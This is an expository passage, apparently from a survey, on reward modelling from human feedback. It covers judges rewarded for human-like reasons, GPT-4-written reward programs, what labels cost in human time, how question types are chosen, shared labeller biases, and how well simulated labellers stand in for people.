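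Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. On maths problems, correct answers hardly ever came with faulty reasoning.

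Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In the experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the share of human reasons that the judge also gave fell from 25% to 21% after such training, and the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of a judge's reasons helps predict how well RLHF with that judge will work, even after accounting for the accuracy of its verdicts.

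### Rewarding the judge for people's reasons

The remedy in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is to reward the judge only if its verdict is right and its reasons match a person's. GPT-5 first splits each human explanation into separate points. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and another language model matches them one to one with the human points. The reward is

(1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of the precision at each match / number of human points)

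Precision at each reason is the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match a human point. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so a correct verdict scores (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. A correct verdict with no matching reasons scores 0.

With this reward, a Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, a test with difficult reasoning questions. When rewarded only for its verdicts, it scored 84.9 and 75.7. A policy trained against the new judge also scored higher in creative writing, 69.1 compared with 62.0. The reward still has to include the verdict, because judges rewarded only for their reasons gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

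This method needs a human explanation for every training pair, and most preference datasets contain only labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore developed RM-NLHF, which extends the signal to pairs without critiques. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points match the human critique well enough. The measure is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where recall is the share of the human points that the judge found. If the person makes two main points and the judge makes three, of which one matches, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. F1 is then 0.4, below the 0.5 that it has to exceed for the bonus.

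A language model judged critiques more reliably when it compared them with a human critique. In a check on 49 examples, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique.

A helper model called MetaRM predicts the bonus for pairs without human critiques. It trains on the pairs that have critiques and keeps training as the judge improves. A fixed helper became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, much as labels gathered at the start of training went out of date in Pong. Giving the bonus only to pairs with critiques, without MetaRM, was worse than giving no bonus, apparently because pairs with and without critiques then followed different reward rules.

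The reported gain from the bonus is too large. The paper gives the 7-billion-parameter judge an overall score of 64.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 without the bonus. But the seven scores average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The evidence from policy training is stronger. Four language models compared policies trained against the two judges. On average, they preferred the policy from the judge with the bonus 52% of the time and the other policy 39% of the time, with the rest ties. The policy from the judge with the bonus also gave shorter responses. Training the judge with the bonus took 17 to 26% longer.

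### Critiques for one pair in five

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for 12,000 of 60,000 training pairs. They argue that a single number discards most of what a critique contains, and their helper, MetaCritic, keeps more of it. One part of MetaCritic writes a list of key points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. The other marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e points of each kind, the score is

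2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so a false statement counts twice as much as an omission. Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give 6/9 = 0.67. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of this score.

The key points also help when the judge gets every attempt at a pair wrong. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same pair, so the judge learns nothing if all the rewards are 0. EnGRICH then shows the judge the key points and what one of its critiques got wrong, without revealing the correct verdict, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the judge trains on it.

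MetaCritic learns what key points look like from human critiques. On the other 48,000 pairs, it continues to learn from the preference labels, and its lists of key points earn more reward if they give higher scores to critiques that led to the right verdict. After training, the judge works without MetaCritic.

Li and colleagues also tested the earlier methods on the same models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

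| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for a right verdict with matching reasons | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RM-NLHF looked clearly better than rewarding verdicts alone in its own paper, but here the two did about equally well. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues did nearly as well, even though it can use only pairs with critiques, which were a fifth of the total. EnGRICH gained about three points over verdicts alone on both models.

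The next table shows what happened when Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH from the Gemma judge. The last column is the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques.

| Version | Average score | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1% |
| No second attempt with key points | 69.3 | 19.9% |
| No reward for covering key points | 68.2 | 25.8% |
| Key points used only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques | 67.4 | 22.1% |
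| Key-point writer fixed after its initial training | 66.7 | 23.0% |

Using key points only on the pairs with human critiques gave the same average score as rewarding verdicts alone. The gain in accuracy therefore depended on extending key points to the other 48,000 pairs. Freezing the key-point writer after its initial training also removed the gain, even though the judge still received key points for every pair.

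Results improved as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 while all 60,000 preference labels were kept, so the critiques contributed something the labels did not. But some of the gain may come from the large Qwen model that turned human critiques into key points and labelled examples for MetaCritic.

The improvement carried over to policies. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, training against the verdict-only judge lowered a small Qwen model's score from 84.8 to 83.7, while training against the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1.

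### Comments that change a reward program

A comment can also change a reward written as code. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward programs. The system trains a policy on each and returns the best program to GPT-4 with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and the cycle runs five times. The final programs worked better than expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 robot tasks. L2R, an earlier system that filled in a template with ready-made reward terms, did worse on complex tasks.

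For one task, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with comments from a person, who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change. GPT-4 then used the comments to rewrite the reward. Twenty people compared videos of the result with videos of the best automatic version. A large majority preferred the version based on comments, which ran more slowly but looked steadier and safer. The study covered only one behaviour, so it's unclear how well the approach works in general.

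People can read the program this approach produces. If somebody writes that Hopper lands too hard, the new program might subtract 0.2 times the speed of impact, and anyone who reads code can check whether GPT-4's change matches the comment. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward, as with the backflip formula. This approach leaves the combining to GPT-4. But the program can only use quantities that the simulator provides, so it has no direct measure of elegance. Each revision also requires new training runs before the person can see its effect.

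### Unclear comments and disagreement over reasons

Writing a comment takes longer than choosing between two responses, though the extra work is smaller if annotators already explain their choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that asking for those explanations as separate points adds no burden. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their data and human evaluations, but their annotators also compared summaries and wrote ideal ones, so the cost of the comments alone can't be worked out from that total.

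The quality of comments varies with who writes them. Scheurer and colleagues (2022) wrote the comments themselves and often said what the summary should include. Training on 100 of these comments produced better summaries than those of the model that wrote the first drafts, while training on 100 comments from hired annotators produced worse ones.

People also disagree about reasons. When Wang, Liu and colleagues built a creative-writing test, three annotators judged each of 350 examples and listed their reasons. The team kept only the 207 examples on which the annotators agreed. A single annotator's critique may therefore be a poor standard for judging a model's reasons, especially when taste matters.

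Scoring a judge by how well its reasons match the annotator's can penalise it for being more thorough. Suppose the annotator names one main fault, and the judge names that fault and two others that are equally real. The judge's recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and RM-NLHF gives it no bonus.

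## Human time, human error and the choice of question type

A learner that needs fewer labels can still take more of people's time if each label takes longer to give. Suppose random selection needs 1,000 easy comparisons at 4 seconds each, and a careful selection rule gets the same result from 300 hard ones at 20 seconds each. The easy comparisons take about 67 minutes in total and the hard ones take 100, so the rule cuts the number of labels by 70% but takes 50% more time. It would save time only if the hard comparisons took less than about 13.3 seconds each.

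### Why some questions take longer

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reviews research in psychology and neuroscience showing that people decide more slowly when they only slightly prefer one option. A rule that selects questions with nearly tied options therefore tends to get slow answers, which are also the least reliable.

The time a person takes to answer contains information about how strongly they prefer one option. If a person always picks A over B, their choices show that they strongly prefer A, but not how strongly. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that answer times help most with such strong preferences, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses answer times to train reward models. The signal is noisy because a slow answer can also mean that the text was long or the person was interrupted.

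Questions can be both informative and easy to answer. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, choosing questions by information gain, which favours those a person can answer confidently, led to slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. In their driving and throwing tasks with people, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart than information gain did. The study measured ease by participants' ratings, not by answer times.

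### Counting seconds instead of answers

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed crowdworkers who judged whether words have a positive or negative connotation. Some questions asked people to pick the most positive of n words and label it. Others asked them to rank all n words and mark where the positive ones end. The average times in seconds were roughly

picking: 4.01 + 0.63n

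ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n

The next table combines these times with the number of answers a simulated learner needed to classify 75% of words correctly. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

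Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than labelling but only 42% less time, and picking was slightly faster still.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues propose choosing the question with the highest information rate:

expected information in bits / expected time in seconds

By this measure, the best option was to have people rank ten words, which takes about 44 seconds. They report that this rule cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. If people only pick one word, it is best to show them three. Picking from ten words reduced the error more per answer than picking from three, but less per second.

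These results may not carry over to longer material, because a word takes an instant to read, while four long responses could take several minutes. The researchers measured the times with live participants but simulated the answers from existing human scores. The 4.4 seconds for a single label appears to be an extrapolation, because it equals the average of the two formulas at n = 1.

A fairer test gives each method the same amount of a person's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this with a tool for comparing groups of robot behaviours. Participants spent 21 minutes with each tool, and groupwise comparison produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two tools were equally good, groupwise comparison would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

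### What an answer costs

Pay depends on what people have to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of language-model responses for overall quality and £0.60 to check a pair for specific errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical quality judgement took less than a minute and a half and an error check less than three minutes. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) describes longer tasks, in which people checked summaries closely, explained the errors and corrected the summary. These tasks paid $1.20 to $2.00 at a rate of $12 an hour, or six to ten minutes each.

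The difference between counting labels and counting hours matters more when experts give the feedback. If a specialist charges $100 an hour, 1,000 four-second comparisons cost about $110, while 1,000 ten-minute checks cost about $16,700. Spending more on computing to avoid a question makes much more sense for the ten-minute checks.

### Telling people what to look for

A robot can also make a question easier by explaining what it needs to know. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee from a person's demonstrations. Someone who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may forget to keep it away from a laptop, so the demonstrations give misleading evidence about the laptop. The method keeps what the robot learned about the features the person handled well and discards what it learned about the neglected ones. It then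 uses information gain to select pairs that differ mainly in the neglected features. The robot can also name a neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it.

Twelve people answered both ordinary and targeted questions, with and without explanations. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Targeting and explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Only explanations reduced reported workload.

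Merker and colleagues also compared workload scores with those of another group, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for moving the arm, a difference that could be due to chance.

A drawback of explanations is that people who judge only the distance to the laptop don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results with explanations improved quickly and then declined. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature. The human study gave the robot a correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to work out, and told participants the goals.

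### Choosing the kind of question

A robot that can request different kinds of feedback has to choose among them as well as choosing what to ask about. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, apply one formula to both decisions. For a possible question x, the expected information is

Σ P(c|x) × KL(P(θ|c, x), P(θ))

where the sum runs over the possible answers c, and θ stands for the unknown reward. The KL divergence measures how far an answer would move the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot works this out for every available demonstration request, comparison and other question, then asks the one with the highest value.

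The best kind of question depends on the rationality factor β, which measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose a robot can take 100 routes. One has a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the robot already knows that the best route is one of four. It can ask the person to demonstrate any of the 100 routes, or to compare two of the four.

| β | Chance that the demonstration shows the best route | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
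|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 3 | 17% | 0.24 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 5 | 60% | 1.12 bits | 0.47 bits |

A reliable teacher can identify the best route in a single demonstration, but an unreliable one usually demonstrates one of the 96 routes that the robot had already ruled out, which teaches it nothing. A comparison leaves those routes out. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues also found that demonstrations were the most informative when the teacher was reliable (high β) and comparisons when the teacher was unreliable (low β). This counts against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons.

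The formula does not include the time each type of feedback takes, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. If a demonstration takes 30 seconds and a comparison takes 5 seconds, the comparison in the example gives more information per second (0.09 bits) than the demonstration (0.04 bits), even when β is 5.

The robot also has to estimate β. Ghosal and colleagues did this by asking people to pursue a known goal and fitting β to their choices. Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, and the robot is deciding between the true reward and its opposite. The mistake shifts the odds against the true reward by a factor of 2.7 if β is set to 1, but by a factor of 148 if β is set to 5, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward.

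In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by using slippery controls, so the study tested whether the method could adapt to unreliable demonstrations and did not measure how unreliable they usually are.

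When people choose the kind of feedback themselves, their choice is also evidence. If somebody could have corrected a robot's path but switched it off instead, they may have thought no available correction was good enough. Jeon and colleagues showed in a small simulation that a robot can rule out more rewards by taking this choice into account.

### Learning from several kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were *descriptions*, which score a whole group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. A program generated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each kind.

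Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually led to the best policies, though demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions were also more robust when the researchers added errors. A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policy would perform.

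Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d, another two-legged robot, it did no better than the average single kind. Giving less weight to uncertain models didn't reliably solve this, perhaps because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

The experiment can't show which kind of feedback makes the best use of people's time, because it compared equal numbers of answers. Ten thousand ratings at 4 seconds each would take about 11 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations at 30 seconds each would take about 83. The program also calculated each description from the group's true rewards, and people may struggle to judge such groups. Metz and colleagues recommend studies with people to find realistic error rates for each kind.

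### Errors that repetition can't remove

When several people answer the same question, their random errors tend to cancel out, but errors that most of them share do not. The table shows how often a majority gets a comparison right, assuming people answer independently.

| Number of people | Each person is right 70% of the time | Each person is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
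| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% |

In the last column, most people make the same mistake, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more confident. Asking more people makes the wrong result almost certain. High agreement between labellers therefore does not prove that they are right.

To test the effect of confident wording, Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to write cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the output. The researchers also checked a sample of it themselves.

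| Style | Texts in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Texts in which the authors found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them. They had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. The authors' figures are rough because the authors checked at most about 60 texts in each style. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

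Agreement between crowdworkers was lowest for factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and highest for refusals to answer (0.94). A separate group gave the responses overall scores, and factual errors lowered these much less than refusals did. Assertive responses also got higher scores (correlation 0.68), though the study can't show whether assertiveness caused this. Later tests by Liu and colleagues found that several reward models had a similar tendency to overrate attractive wrong answers.

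A learner that makes better use of each label may pick up such a bias from fewer labels. If people choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one 60% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the wrong answer a reward 0.41 higher. Active querying could lead the model to learn this bias even sooner, because pairs in which confidence and accuracy conflict are especially useful for learning how much people value each. Information gain measures what an answer reveals about people's choices, whether or not those choices are mistaken.

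In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β improved learning from people who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not from people who were too optimistic. A lower β makes the learner give less weight to every answer, but it doesn't account for the direction in which people tend to be wrong.

Changing the task may work better. When people checked responses for specific errors before scoring them, their overall scores reflected almost every type of error more closely. Checking takes more time per answer, and people can still miss errors. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be careful.

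### How far simulated labellers can stand in for people

Most tests of active querying use simulated labellers, which is the main weakness of the evidence. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* why researchers use them. A program answers immediately, so researchers can test many methods quickly. Its true reward is also known, unlike a person's, so they can measure how good the final policy is.

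B-Pref includes one perfect labeller and five with a single human-like quirk each:

- One chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes more mistakes on close pairs.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One skips pairs in which neither clip is good enough.
- One calls similar clips equal.
- One gives more weight to the end of a clip. A reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of a reward at the end.

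The methods that Lee and colleagues tested often did badly with the two labellers that give wrong answers. On a four-legged robot, the methods did better with the labellers that skip pairs or declare ties than with the perfect one. None of these labellers gets tired or takes longer over a hard question, and these tasks would have no equivalent of a bias towards confident text.

Studies comparing human labels with simulated ones have found gaps of different sizes. In the robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human labels were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores over seven datasets of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with simulated ones. On one walking dataset the gap was much larger, with scores of 90.8 for human labels and 108.1 for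 simulated ones.

Simulated labels can be harder to learn from than human ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one comparison method did much worse with simulated labels than with human labels, and the paper warns against treating the two as interchangeable. For ratings, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small performance gap between simulated ratings and those of eight people. But the people, unlike the simulated labeller, often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

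These checks compare people with programs, so they do not test whether chosen questions beat random ones when people answer them. A selection rule that beats random choice with a simulated labeller could lose its advantage with people, particularly if it picks questions that take them longer. The human studies by Bıyık and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues compared one active method with another, and neither had a group that answered random questions.
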